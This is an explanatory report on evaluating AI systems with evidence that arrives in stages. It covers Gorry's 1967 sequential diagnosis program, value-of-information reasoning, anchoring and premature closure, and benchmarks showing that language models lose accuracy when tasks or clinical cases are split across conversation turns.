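# Evaluating AI on Evidence That Arrives in Stages

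## What changes when evidence arrives in stages

A staged-evidence evaluation tests an AI system by giving it the facts of a problem a few at a time, or only when it requests them. Most benchmarks are full-information evaluations, which put everything relevant into one prompt and score a single answer. That format suits exam questions, but a doctor at the start of a consultation does not have the biopsy result, and an engineer called out at night may have only one alarm to go on. To test how a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) would perform in that position, evaluators now withhold evidence and record the model's working conclusion at each stage, what information it requests and when it answers.

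A bone tumour case in Gorry (1967), *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, an MIT doctoral thesis, shows the difference. Gorry ran a diagnostic program twice on each of twelve real patients. The program sorted tumours into nine classes with two-letter codes. Patient 12's case looks easy when the whole record is available at once. The program then gave class PS a probability of 0.99, which matched the pathologist's diagnosis.

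In the second run, Gorry entered only the results of the first ten or so tests. Class CS now led with a probability of 0.42, PS had 0.31, and several other classes shared the rest. The program requested one more test, and the result raised PS to 0.91 and cut CS to 0.06. Two more tests raised PS only to 0.93, and the program then stopped and gave PS as its answer.

Both versions end in the same correct answer, but partway through the staged version, the evidence best supports a wrong one. A program that answered at that point would fail a case it could solve from the full record. The complete version cannot expose this failure because it tests only whether the program recognises the disease from a full description. The staged version also tests how the program handles an early lead that later evidence may contradict.

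Gorry's program did nearly as well with staged evidence as with the full record. In twelve tumour cases, it reached the same decisions both ways, ten of them in agreement with the pathologist, and staging reduced the average number of tests from 30 to 16.7. In nine cases of congenital heart disease, it used seven opening tests and chose an average of 5.8 more, instead of using all 33. The results were broadly comparable, but in one case the true disease's probability fell below 0.01 and the program dropped it from its list. With the full record, the probability was 0.20. The program ranked another disease first both ways, but a doctor reading the longer list from the full record would have seen the right disease on it.

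### Three ways to withhold evidence

In *staged release*, the evaluators fix the schedule in advance, and the model can only wait, answer or revise. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) split published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and revealed one per turn. After each observation, the model either waits or picks one of ten candidate diagnoses. Its choice determines when the case ends but doesn't affect which observation comes next.

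Staged tests differ in whether a model can change its answer. A *commitment* means giving an answer as final or acting on it. In the benchmark of Feng and colleagues, a commitment is irrevocable and closes the case. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model answer at any turn and change its answer later. The names of the moves can mislead. In *TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), a benchmark built on cases from traditional Chinese medicine, the "acquire" move only reveals the next part of the case, although its name suggests that the model asks for something. Every model sees the complaint, then the history, then the examination of tongue and pulse.

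In *active inquiry*, the model gets new evidence only by asking, ordering a test or acting, rather than on a schedule. An *informant*, a person or program that holds the hidden facts, replies. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) had a model act as a doctor and interview a simulated patient for up to twenty questions, and also gave models the same patients as complete records. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) also offered laboratory tests and scans, each with a price. Active inquiry is closer to a real consultation, but its failures are harder to interpret, because a model may miss a diagnosis either by never asking for the decisive fact or by misjudging it. Staged release rules out the first cause, since every model that keeps waiting sees the same facts in the same order.

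Acting in an unknown environment is a harder form of active inquiry because it can violate the assumptions that Gorry (1967) made for the medical program in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*: the diagnostician knows every possible state of the system and the cost of every test, the tests are accurate, and no test changes the system. An X-ray comes close to meeting the last assumption, but restarting a server to see whether a fault clears is both a test and an attempted repair, and it may erase the evidence. Gorry's thesis also used program debugging as an example of diagnosis and counted altering the program's instructions as a test, which strictly breaks the last assumption. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent also lacks a list of possible states, so it has to find out what could be wrong while it learns what its own actions do. Medicine has versions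 of this problem. Feng and colleagues point to two recent simulators, EHRWorld and ChronoMedicalWorld, in which the patient's condition changes under treatment.

### Answering now or waiting

All these designs pose the same decision, and a small example contains most of it. Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses, A, B or C, is true. Before any evidence their probabilities, the *priors*, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each hypothesis also gives every possible finding some chance of appearing, its *likelihood*. Bayes' rule combines the two:

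P(hypothesis | finding) = P(finding | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(finding)

P(finding) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Finding 1 has likelihoods of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 under A, B and C. Multiplying these by the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.40, 0.12 and 0.02, which sum to 0.54. Dividing each by 0.54 gives 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04, so A is well ahead. Finding 2 is rare under A and common under B and C, and if it appears, the same arithmetic makes B the most probable.

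| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of finding 1 | After finding 1 | Likelihood of finding 2 | If finding 2 appears | If finding 2 is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

(The table assumes that once the true hypothesis is fixed, finding 1 has no bearing on whether finding 2 appears. Real symptoms often violate this.)

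After finding 1, one can answer at once or wait to learn whether finding 2 is present. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as a loss of 0. Answering A at once is wrong with probability 0.259, so its expected loss is 0.259. If one waits, finding 2 appears with probability 0.193, and the answer switches to B, which is then wrong 31 per cent of the time. With probability 0.807 finding 2 does not appear, and the answer stays A, which is then wrong 13 per cent of the time. Weighting these error rates by their probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.163. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.096, and it is the right choice only if any loss from waiting itself is smaller than that.

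The whole saving comes from the roughly one case in five in which finding 2 appears and changes the answer. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) gives the general rule. Each possible result of an observation has a best answer, whose expected worth may exceed that of the old answer given the same result. The *value of information* is the average of this difference over the possible results, and the observation is worth making if that value exceeds its cost. A result that could not change the answer adds nothing to the value. This explains why Gorry's program stopped at 0.93. Gorry had set the cost of a misdiagnosis at 100,000 times the cost of a test, so a 7 per cent chance of error still had a high expected cost, but none of the tests the program considered was likely enough to change the answer to justify even its small cost.

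Answering early is not always a mistake. If the penalty for a delay is 0.15, a model should answer A after finding 1. If finding 2 then arrives and B proves true, the answer was wrong, but the decision to give it was still sound. If there is no penalty for waiting, a model that answers A after finding 1 is careless even if A is true. In this report, *premature commitment* means committing to an answer before the evidence supports it, whether or not the answer proves right. How much support is enough depends on the penalties for errors and delays. Feng and colleagues do not penalize waiting in their benchmark, so a model has no delay penalty to avoid by answering before the evidence leaves only one candidate.

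By default, *TCM-DiagCommit* assigns penalties of 0.25 for each further stage of evidence, 5 for a wrong diagnosis, 1 for deferring (ending the case without a diagnosis) and 1.5 for abstaining because the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. In the example, the expected penalty is 1.30 for answering A after finding 1, 1.06 for waiting for finding 2 and then answering, and 1.00 for deferring at once. The plan with the lowest expected penalty, 0.96, is to wait for finding 2, then answer A if it does not appear and defer if it does. Allowing deferral changes the best policy even though the probabilities stay the same.

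Some errors also do more harm than others. Heckerman and colleagues describe a pathologist who gives mononucleosis, a benign infection, a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, 0.1. Waiting for clearer signs lowers the chance of survival if the patient has Hodgkin's, but the treatment is harsh on someone who does not. Two patients with the same slide and the same probabilities can reasonably choose differently. Gorry saw a related effect in simulated tumour cases after setting a very high penalty for missing one class. The program named that class in every case, after relatively few tests and with the probabilities still widely spread. This was roughly the right behaviour given the penalty, though it would look premature if judged by the program's confidence alone.

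The calculation was only approximate, because the program looked just one test ahead. As Heckerman and colleagues point out, two observations may not be worth making separately but be well worth making together, and a program that looks one step ahead will then stop testing too soon. The figure of 0.096 has the same limit, because it includes the value of only one further finding. If more findings were due after that, waiting could be worth more.

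### Programs that stopped to ask

Researchers had built this reasoning into working software long before language models. According to Heckerman and colleagues, Ledley and Lusted proposed the simple Bayesian model for medical diagnosis in 1959, and the first programs applied it to a finished set of findings. Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, presented the thesis work to medical readers with a program that weighed the risk of diagnosing now against the cost of further tests and the value of what they might show. The design was still unusual thirty years later, when Borst (1999), in a commentary also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, contrasted it with the "all at once" approach of most decision systems.

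Some programs used a cruder stopping rule. *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* (Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens, 1972) describes a program that questioned patients at a hospital terminal. It dropped a line of questioning once a diagnosis passed a probability of 0.90, or once no remaining question could separate the two leading diagnoses well enough. A fixed threshold is easy to state, but it ignores costs. In the example above, no hypothesis reaches 0.90 after finding 1 or after either result of finding 2, so a model that relied on the threshold alone would keep waiting however expensive that became.

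Pathfinder, a system for lymph-node disease begun in 1983, took the cost-based approach furthest. *Diagnostic Strategies in the Hypothesis-Directed PATHFINDER System*, by Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, describes an early version that chose its questions based on the diseases still under consideration. The later version covered more than 60 diseases and recommended whichever observation had the highest value of information after costs. Its builders did not let it recommend a diagnosis. They found that final diagnoses changed with the patient's preferences, while the advice on what to look at next barely changed.

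Such programs needed enormous tables of probabilities. Pathfinder's held more than 14,000, most of them an expert's estimates, and Nori and colleagues blame this kind of labour for the approach's failure to spread. Much of a language model's appeal is that it needs no such table, but this also leaves evaluators without an explicit set of beliefs to inspect. They have to ask the model for its beliefs, infer them from its answers, or measure the probability it assigns to each candidate. Feng and colleagues took these measurements in a copy of the conversation so that they would not affect the original.

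### Anchoring and premature closure

Doctors do not do this arithmetic at the bedside, and research on their mistakes supplied two terms that evaluators of language models now use. *Anchoring* means giving a first impression too much weight and adjusting it too little as later findings come in. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) defines *premature closure* as the failure to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. The study examined one hundred diagnostic errors by internists, using records and, where possible, interviews. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 per cent of the errors and system faults to 65 per cent, with many cases showing both. Premature closure was the most common cause, and faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

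The last finding matters most for testing, because a full-information exam largely tests knowledge. If the doctors in these cases mostly knew enough medicine but went wrong in putting the clinical findings together, a written exam would have done little to reveal the problem. A language model could likewise get excellent exam scores and still judge poorly when to stop looking for more evidence.

The study by Graber and colleagues cannot show how often settling early on a diagnosis does harm, because it started from known errors, which came to light through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. It left out cases in which a doctor settled early and was right. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, puts the usual estimate of diagnostic error at 10 to 15 per cent and warns of hindsight and outcome bias in this field. Once the autopsy results are known, any early diagnosis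 that was wrong looks hasty, even if it was reasonable when the doctor made it.

Anchoring and premature closure often occur together, but they are different faults. Mull and co-authors list them separately among nine common cognitive errors in their review of a case with a bad outcome in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*. In the example, a reasoner who sees finding 2 but gives it too little weight, and so still puts A first, has anchored. A reasoner who settles on A after finding 1 and never checks for finding 2 has closed prematurely, though all its probabilities may have been right up to that point. Both answer A, so a test can't distinguish the two faults from final answers alone. It has to keep presenting evidence after the first answer and check whether the model revises it. Fang and colleagues make this possible by allowing revisions, whereas Feng and colleagues end the case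 at the first answer.

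## The same problem given whole and given in pieces

Gorry's program made the same tumour diagnoses from staged evidence as from the full record. Language models do much worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave fifteen models the same tasks in one message and spread over several, and scores fell by an average of 39 per cent when the information was spread out. The tasks are things people ask chatbots to do, such as writing a short program or solving a word problem, so the answers are easier to check than a diagnosis. (MINT, a medical benchmark, applies the same design to clinical cases.)

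### Cutting up an instruction

Each test item starts as a complete instruction from an existing benchmark. In one, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The staged version splits the problem into five pieces, or *shards*. The first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others mention his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. If the melting comes last, a model that answers one turn early will get three hours, which fits the facts so far, instead of the correct five.

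The first shard always states the goal. Each of the others adds one fact and has to make sense in any order. A language model proposed the shards, and the researchers tested whether the splitting had lost anything. They ran each instruction ten times in its original wording, ten times as a bulleted list of all its shards, and ten times with the list shuffled. If either list scored below 80 per cent of the original wording's score, they dropped the instruction. They reviewed the rest by hand and edited them where necessary.

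In the conversations, the informant is a user simulated by the small model GPT-4o-mini. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits what the tested model has just said. The tested model isn't told that the first message is incomplete, but if it asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user can reply with the target. The design falls between staged release and active inquiry, because a question can change the order of the facts, but the user keeps revealing them even if the model never asks.

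Another program sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer, and a task-specific checker scores the attempts. The conversation ends when an attempt is right or the shards run out. The model can therefore replace an early wrong answer, which can lower the score only by making later answers worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the ICLR version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that this favours the staged condition, because the model gets credit for its best attempt on any turn, while a model given the whole instruction gets only one try.

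### What the control rules out

The experiment has three main conditions. In the *full* condition, the model gets the original instruction. In the *sharded* condition, it gets the instruction in pieces, or shards, over several turns. The *concatenated control* lists all the shards in one message. A drop in performance from full to concatenated comes from the rewording or from information lost in the splitting. A further drop from concatenated to sharded comes from delivering the same pieces over a conversation.

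Laban and colleagues sharded about 600 instructions across six tasks and ran each one ten times per model in every condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest available in early 2025. These are the average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Share of full score kept when sharded |
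|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52% |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The last column averages 62 per cent, so GPT-4.1 lost an average of 38 per cent of its score, close to the average for all fifteen models. The headline figure is therefore a mean of relative losses, so a fall from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries counts as much as a fall from 93 to 46 on database queries. Every model scored lower on every task when it was given in pieces, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84 per cent of its score on Python functions but only 35 per cent on tool calls.

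In the concatenated control, models kept on average 95 per cent of their score on the full instructions. That figure is high partly because the selection step had already removed instructions that scored badly as a list. But for the instructions that remained, lost information can't explain a fall of 39 per cent.

The step from concatenated to sharded still changes several things at once. The model starts with incomplete information, the facts are spread over turns, and the model also reads its own earlier replies. A small extra experiment on translation helps separate these changes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document, either whole or as it arrived two sentences at a time, and scored about the same both ways. The measure is crude because it counts overlapping words and phrases, but the result suggests that several turns do little harm when each piece can be handled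 separately, unlike in the snowball problem, where one late fact changes the whole answer.

### Good runs and bad runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same task can go well on one run and badly on the next. The ten runs per instruction let Laban and colleagues measure this. Their *aptitude* score is the 90th percentile of the ten results, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the distance between a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model writes the same table caption ten times in each condition, with these invented scores:

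| Condition | Ten scores, in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72, 72, 78, 80, 80, 80, 82, 84, 86, 86 | 80 | 86 | 14 |
| Sharded | 20, 20, 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 75, 80, 80 | 52 | 80 | 60 |

The average drops by 35 per cent, mostly because the bad runs get worse. Good runs are nearly as good as before.

The real results followed the same pattern. Across the fifteen models, aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, and its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24. The stronger models were much steadier than the weaker ones with full instructions, but that advantage mostly disappeared with sharded instructions, where the gap between a good and a bad run was about 50 points for nearly every model.

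Aptitude and unreliability need careful interpretation on the four tasks where an answer scores 100 if right and 0 if wrong. On these tasks, a model that solves an instruction in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. High aptitude means only that at least a few runs succeeded, and a moderate fall in the success rate will appear almost entirely as higher unreliability.

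The distinction still matters. In an example from the paper, a model always solves nine of ten instructions when it gets them whole, but its average falls from 90 to 60 when it gets them in pieces. It might fail three of the nine every time, which would give an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve each of the nine in only six or seven runs out of ten, which would give an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. The measured results are much closer to the second case. A model that fails a sharded task can often solve it on another run, so Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong instead of persisting with it.

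Reducing the randomness doesn't remove the problem. At a temperature of zero, where a model almost always picks its most probable next word, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions but stayed near 30 on sharded ones, even when the simulated user was also set to zero. Models don't always repeat their answers exactly even at that setting, and the researchers attribute the remaining unreliability to tiny differences in early replies, which change what the user reveals next and what the model later builds on. Such differences have much less room to grow in a single answer.

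### Fewer pieces and reminders

Giving a chatbot one fact per turn is extreme, so Laban and colleagues also varied the number of shards. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into seven, six and so on down to one. Both models they tested became less reliable as soon as an instruction was split in two. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 32, 45 and 56.

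Laban and colleagues conclude that the size of the pieces makes little difference and that only giving everything at once restores reliability. This slightly overstates the case for GPT-4o, whose bad runs kept getting worse as the pieces got smaller. They also note in the published version that these instructions were harder than usual, since most in the main experiment had only three to five shards. Half of such an instruction can leave out a lot, which may be why so much of the loss came when the instructions were first split in two.

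They also tested whether reminders help. In the *snowball* condition, the user repeats all the earlier shards each time it adds a new one. In the *recap* condition, the conversation runs as before, and then one last message lists every shard and asks the model to try again. The average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks were:

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
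| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Recap works better but is less practical, because in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. It is more useful as a diagnostic. After the recap, GPT-4o has every fact in one list, as it does in the concatenated control, and has had several earlier chances to answer, but it still scores 14 points lower than in the control. Forgotten facts can't explain the difference, because the last message restates them all. The more likely cause is the rest of the conversation, including the model's own earlier answers.

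### Why the early turns do lasting damage

Laban and colleagues propose four causes and looked for all of them in the conversation logs. The first is answering too early. On the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9, against 64.4 when the first attempt came in the final fifth. However, the researchers did not assign models to answer early or late, and harder problems may also lead to earlier guesses. If the fifths are based on each conversation's actual length, part of the gap is also automatic, because a correct first attempt ends the conversation and so always falls in the last fifth.

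The second cause is that models keep relying on what they have already written. In one logged conversation, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without yet saying what he baked. The model invents four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and assigns calories to each. Three turns later it is still adjusting the invented pastries. It eventually calculates the calories in what Andrew actually baked, 40,000 for the cinnamon rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but it does so in separate turns and gives 45,000 as its last answer instead of 85,000. Answers also tend to get longer as old assumptions accumulate. Even the correct Python programs were 27 per cent longer in the sharded condition than in the full one.

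The third is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at every turn, so the model's citations partly indicate which ones it used. By the eighth turn, 20 per cent of citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13 per cent to those from the first, but only 8 per cent each to those from the second and third.

Long replies are a fourth possible cause, because they leave more room for unsupported assumptions. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored better than those with the longest, but on tool calls the shortest did worst. Reply length may also explain why extra reasoning did not help. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their replies were a third longer.

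All of this evidence is correlational, and the recap experiment supports the second cause better than the logs do. The researchers also tried to change the behaviour directly by telling GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification, but its average score over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

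Laban's group repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, the loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new loss as relative to the concatenated control, whereas the original 39 per cent was relative to the full instruction. Relative to the control, the original loss would have been about 36 per cent.

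In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (September 2026) applied the design to a different task, answering factual questions with the help of a document search. They split 750 questions, each requiring several linked facts, and tested ten models, running the search again at every turn. When the search used everything the user had said so far, performance fell by an average of 11.7 per cent. Unreliability rose by 47 per cent, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, much the same pattern as in the original study.

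The smaller loss is weak evidence of progress. Several of the ten models were old, and Laban and colleagues had already predicted that models would lose less on tasks with short, extracted answers than on tasks that require them to keep revising a long piece of work. The results for individual models are more informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but still lost 5.4 points out of 100. Google's Gemma-4-31B ranked only fifth with complete questions and lost just 0.7 points, though its unreliability nearly doubled. So a high score on complete questions doesn't guarantee a small loss, and at least one model now avoids most of the fall in its average score. Both sets of results predate the models released in the last months of 2026.

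The concatenated control in this study also revealed a problem that the original had largely screened out. With a simple keyword search, scores fell by 11.7 points when the question was rewritten as a list of clues, then recovered by 5.2 points when the clues came one at a time, because each turn gave the search another chance to find the right document. Anyone who compared only the full and sharded conditions would have blamed the conversation for a loss caused by the rewording. With no search, the rewording still accounted for 2.5 of the 4.0 points lost.

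Conversation still lowered scores independently of its effect on search. When Handa and Azad compared only pairs of runs in which the search had found every supporting document both ways, the sharded version scored 11.6 points lower. Reminders of earlier clues worked better here than in the original study. They could recover all the lost points for search methods that first use a language model to pick out names or key terms, but recovered only some of them for other methods.

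### What a full-information score overstates

These results don't establish that full-information scores overstate competence by a third or more, partly because the user was simulated. Laban and colleagues concede that revealing one shard per turn "can seem unrealistic and adversarial", and in the published version they call the experiment a stress test. They still think it underestimates the trouble in real conversations, because their user always states the goal first, never changes its mind and eventually supplies every fact. Real people often don't behave this way, and the researchers cite a study in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window revealed all of it only 34 per cent of the time.

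But real users are also more helpful than the simulated user in some ways. They can put most of the facts in the first message, and someone who gets the answer "three hours" can object that the model has forgotten the melting. The simulated user rarely corrected a mistake and mostly added the next fact. The 39 per cent could therefore be too high or too low, so it is not a good estimate of the loss in ordinary use.

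Data from real conversations don't settle the matter either. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' own questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. The third question may be harder than the first, though. Unless the same problem is also given whole, there is no way to tell how much of the fall comes from the conversation.

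*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) raises a different objection, that shuffled facts can make a problem incoherent, for example by changing a variable before defining it. This would be serious if the order were random, but in the published method the simulated user picks the shard that best fits the conversation, and the selection step has already removed instructions that scored badly when presented as a shuffled list. Some awkward sequences probably remain, but they are unlikely to explain a loss that appears even when the problem is split into only two pieces.

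The other difficulty is what "competence" means. If the models lacked the ability to solve these problems from scattered facts, closing the gap should require new skills or a better teacher. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) closed most of it by having models learn from themselves. The researchers first trained five small open models, whose scores had fallen by at least 31 per cent in the sharded condition, on example conversations where the right response to an incomplete question was to wait or ask for what was missing. They then ran each model on the same problem once with all the shards in a single list and once through a conversation, and adjusted the conversational version until its final answer resembled the one from the list.

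On school mathematics, the trained models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-list score, closing 75 to 100 per cent of the gap. A little further training also closed most of the gap on database queries and tool calls. The models were small and the tasks fairly simple, but this result is hard to explain if the models lacked the necessary ability. The full-information score was a roughly accurate measure of what the models could work out, but a poor guide to what a user would get from them in a conversation.

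The opposite fault was also easy to produce in training. After only the first stage of training, the models tended to keep deferring when they should have answered, so teaching them to wait was not enough.

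## Answering before the evidence is in

Laban and colleagues found that conversations with early answers tended to go badly. Answering early may have caused this, but models may also have guessed earlier on harder problems. Fang and colleagues separated the two possibilities with MINT, which gives a model the same facts in the same order and changes only when the model sees the question.

MINT contains 1,035 diagnostic cases from five existing question sets. An open model, Qwen3-32B, split each case into shards, which are spread over about nine turns on average, and labelled every shard with one of 13 clinical categories, such as vital signs, medication history or laboratory results. The labels let the researchers move one kind of evidence and leave the rest in place. When the shards were joined back together as a control, the eleven tested models scored on average less than one point below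 their score on the original text, so the splitting lost little information.

In the *question-first* condition, the model receives the question and answer options before any information about the patient. At each turn it must either wait, answer, or change an earlier answer, and it is instructed to wait if the information is insufficient. In the *question-last* condition, the model receives the question and options only on the final turn.

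These are the results, in per cent, on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

| Model | Full case | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
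| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 57.0 |

GPT-5-mini's first answers score 19 points below its result on the full case, but by the last turn it has made up almost all of the difference. Asking the question last improves its score by 18.5 points over its first answers but only 0.2 over its last ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 starts with a smaller loss, 6.4 points, and also recovers most of it. For strong models, then, the harm depends largely on whether anyone acts on the first answer. The loss matters if a hospital starts treatment based on that answer, but it mostly disappears if the model can keep revising until the record is complete.

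Weaker models do not recover as well. Med42-70B, a medically tuned model, ends 11 points below its question-last score, and MedGemma-1.5-4B barely improves on its first answers. Answering early seems to lower these models' final accuracy, even though they are free to change their answers.

The first-answer score is only a rough guide to what would happen if first answers were binding. The instructions offer "change" as an ordinary move, so a model can give a tentative early answer without penalty. A model that knew its first answer was final might wait longer, but Fang and colleagues did not test that.

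The question-first accuracies count only the cases a model answered, and Claude left 21.7 per cent of all cases unanswered, even after seeing every fact. Despite its 93.2 per cent accuracy, it therefore answered only about 73 per cent of all cases correctly, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5-mini. When the question came last, Claude left only 2 per cent unanswered. This order helped GPT-5-mini by preventing hasty answers, but it helped Claude mainly by getting it to answer at all.

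### How early the answers come

Across all models and datasets, question-last scores were an average of 20.1 points higher than first-answer scores. The largest gain, 62.6 points, was for Med42-70B on a set of dermatology cases, but it is weak evidence about the value of waiting because this model answered 99.9 per cent of cases as soon as it saw the question, before it had any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9 per cent of cases and Claude in 3.7 per cent. Fang and colleagues describe the question-last condition as an analytic control and not a realistic way to use a model, since someone who consults a doctor usually wants to know from the start what is wrong.

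They also report that over 55 per cent of answers came within the first two turns. That percentage accompanies a plot for GPT-5-mini on cases recut into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns, and two turns are half of the shortest version. In cases with nine turns, the average first answer came on turn 1.0 for Med42-70B, 3.7 for GPT-5-mini, 6.5 for Claude and 7.2 for MedGemma-27B. The models that answered later lost less accuracy relative to the full case, but MedGemma-27B never answered 47 per cent of these cases and Claude never answered 22 per cent. If the unanswered cases were the hardest, waiting looks more effective than it was.

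Of the early answers, 18.5 per cent were wrong. MINT cannot show which of the right ones were premature, because it does not mark the *sufficiency point*, the first stage at which the evidence rules out all but one candidate answer. Feng and colleagues do mark it in their cases. Some early answers may also have been right for reasons unrelated to the patient. Med42-70B's first answer was right in 40.7 per cent of the nine-turn cases, when it had seen only the question and the options. Random guessing among four or five options would be right 20 to 25 per cent of the time. The options may give hints, or the model may have been trained on these public questions.

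A follow-up on the same cases, *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows how much multiple-choice options help. Seven models again received all the evidence before the question. They averaged 76.9 per cent with options and 57.0 per cent when they had to name the disease themselves. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 94.4 to 75.0 per cent. The scores without options may be too high, because two doctors reviewing a sample confirmed only 69 per cent of the matches an AI judge had accepted. Deferring the question therefore restores accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, which is easier than an open diagnosis.

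### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues call evidence that prompts a model to answer at once a *lure*, and laboratory results are their main example. They took the 249 MedQA cases that include such results and placed the results early, in the middle or late, which meant turn 2, 5 or 10 in ten-turn conversations. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0 per cent of cases when they appeared on turn 2, but in only 13.9 per cent when they appeared on turn 5 and 8.3 per cent when they appeared on turn 10. With the results on turn 2, the rate was 88.0 per cent for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and 45.5 per cent for other diseases.

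Part of this contrast arises because the model has already answered many of the cases by turn 5 or 10, leaving fewer first answers to give. A fairer measure would be the share of still unanswered cases that the model answers when the results arrive. The sample also looks small, since all these percentages match whole numbers of cases in a sample of just 36, 25 of them lab-dependent. First answers came earlier overall when the laboratory results came earlier, so the results probably do prompt the model to answer, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

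Early laboratory results also did not make first answers less accurate overall. On the full set of 249 cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.8 per cent of the time with early results, 77.6 per cent with middle ones and 77.1 per cent with late ones. Claude's figures were 71.5, 75.6 and 69.1 per cent. One likely reason is that a laboratory result is often informative, so an answer on turn 2 that uses it may rest on better evidence than an answer on turn 4 without it. The averages also combine opposite changes in different specialties. When the results moved from early to late, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's first answers rose from 55 to 91 per cent in dermatology and fell from 65 to 48 per cent in obstetrics and gynaecology, though these groups have only 11 and 23 cases.

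Fang and colleagues nevertheless advise holding back laboratory results to prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. That number is the gap between Claude's first answers and its answers when the question came last, and some of it reflects cases that Claude never answered. Because the laboratory results came late in both conditions, the gap supports deferring the question but not the results.

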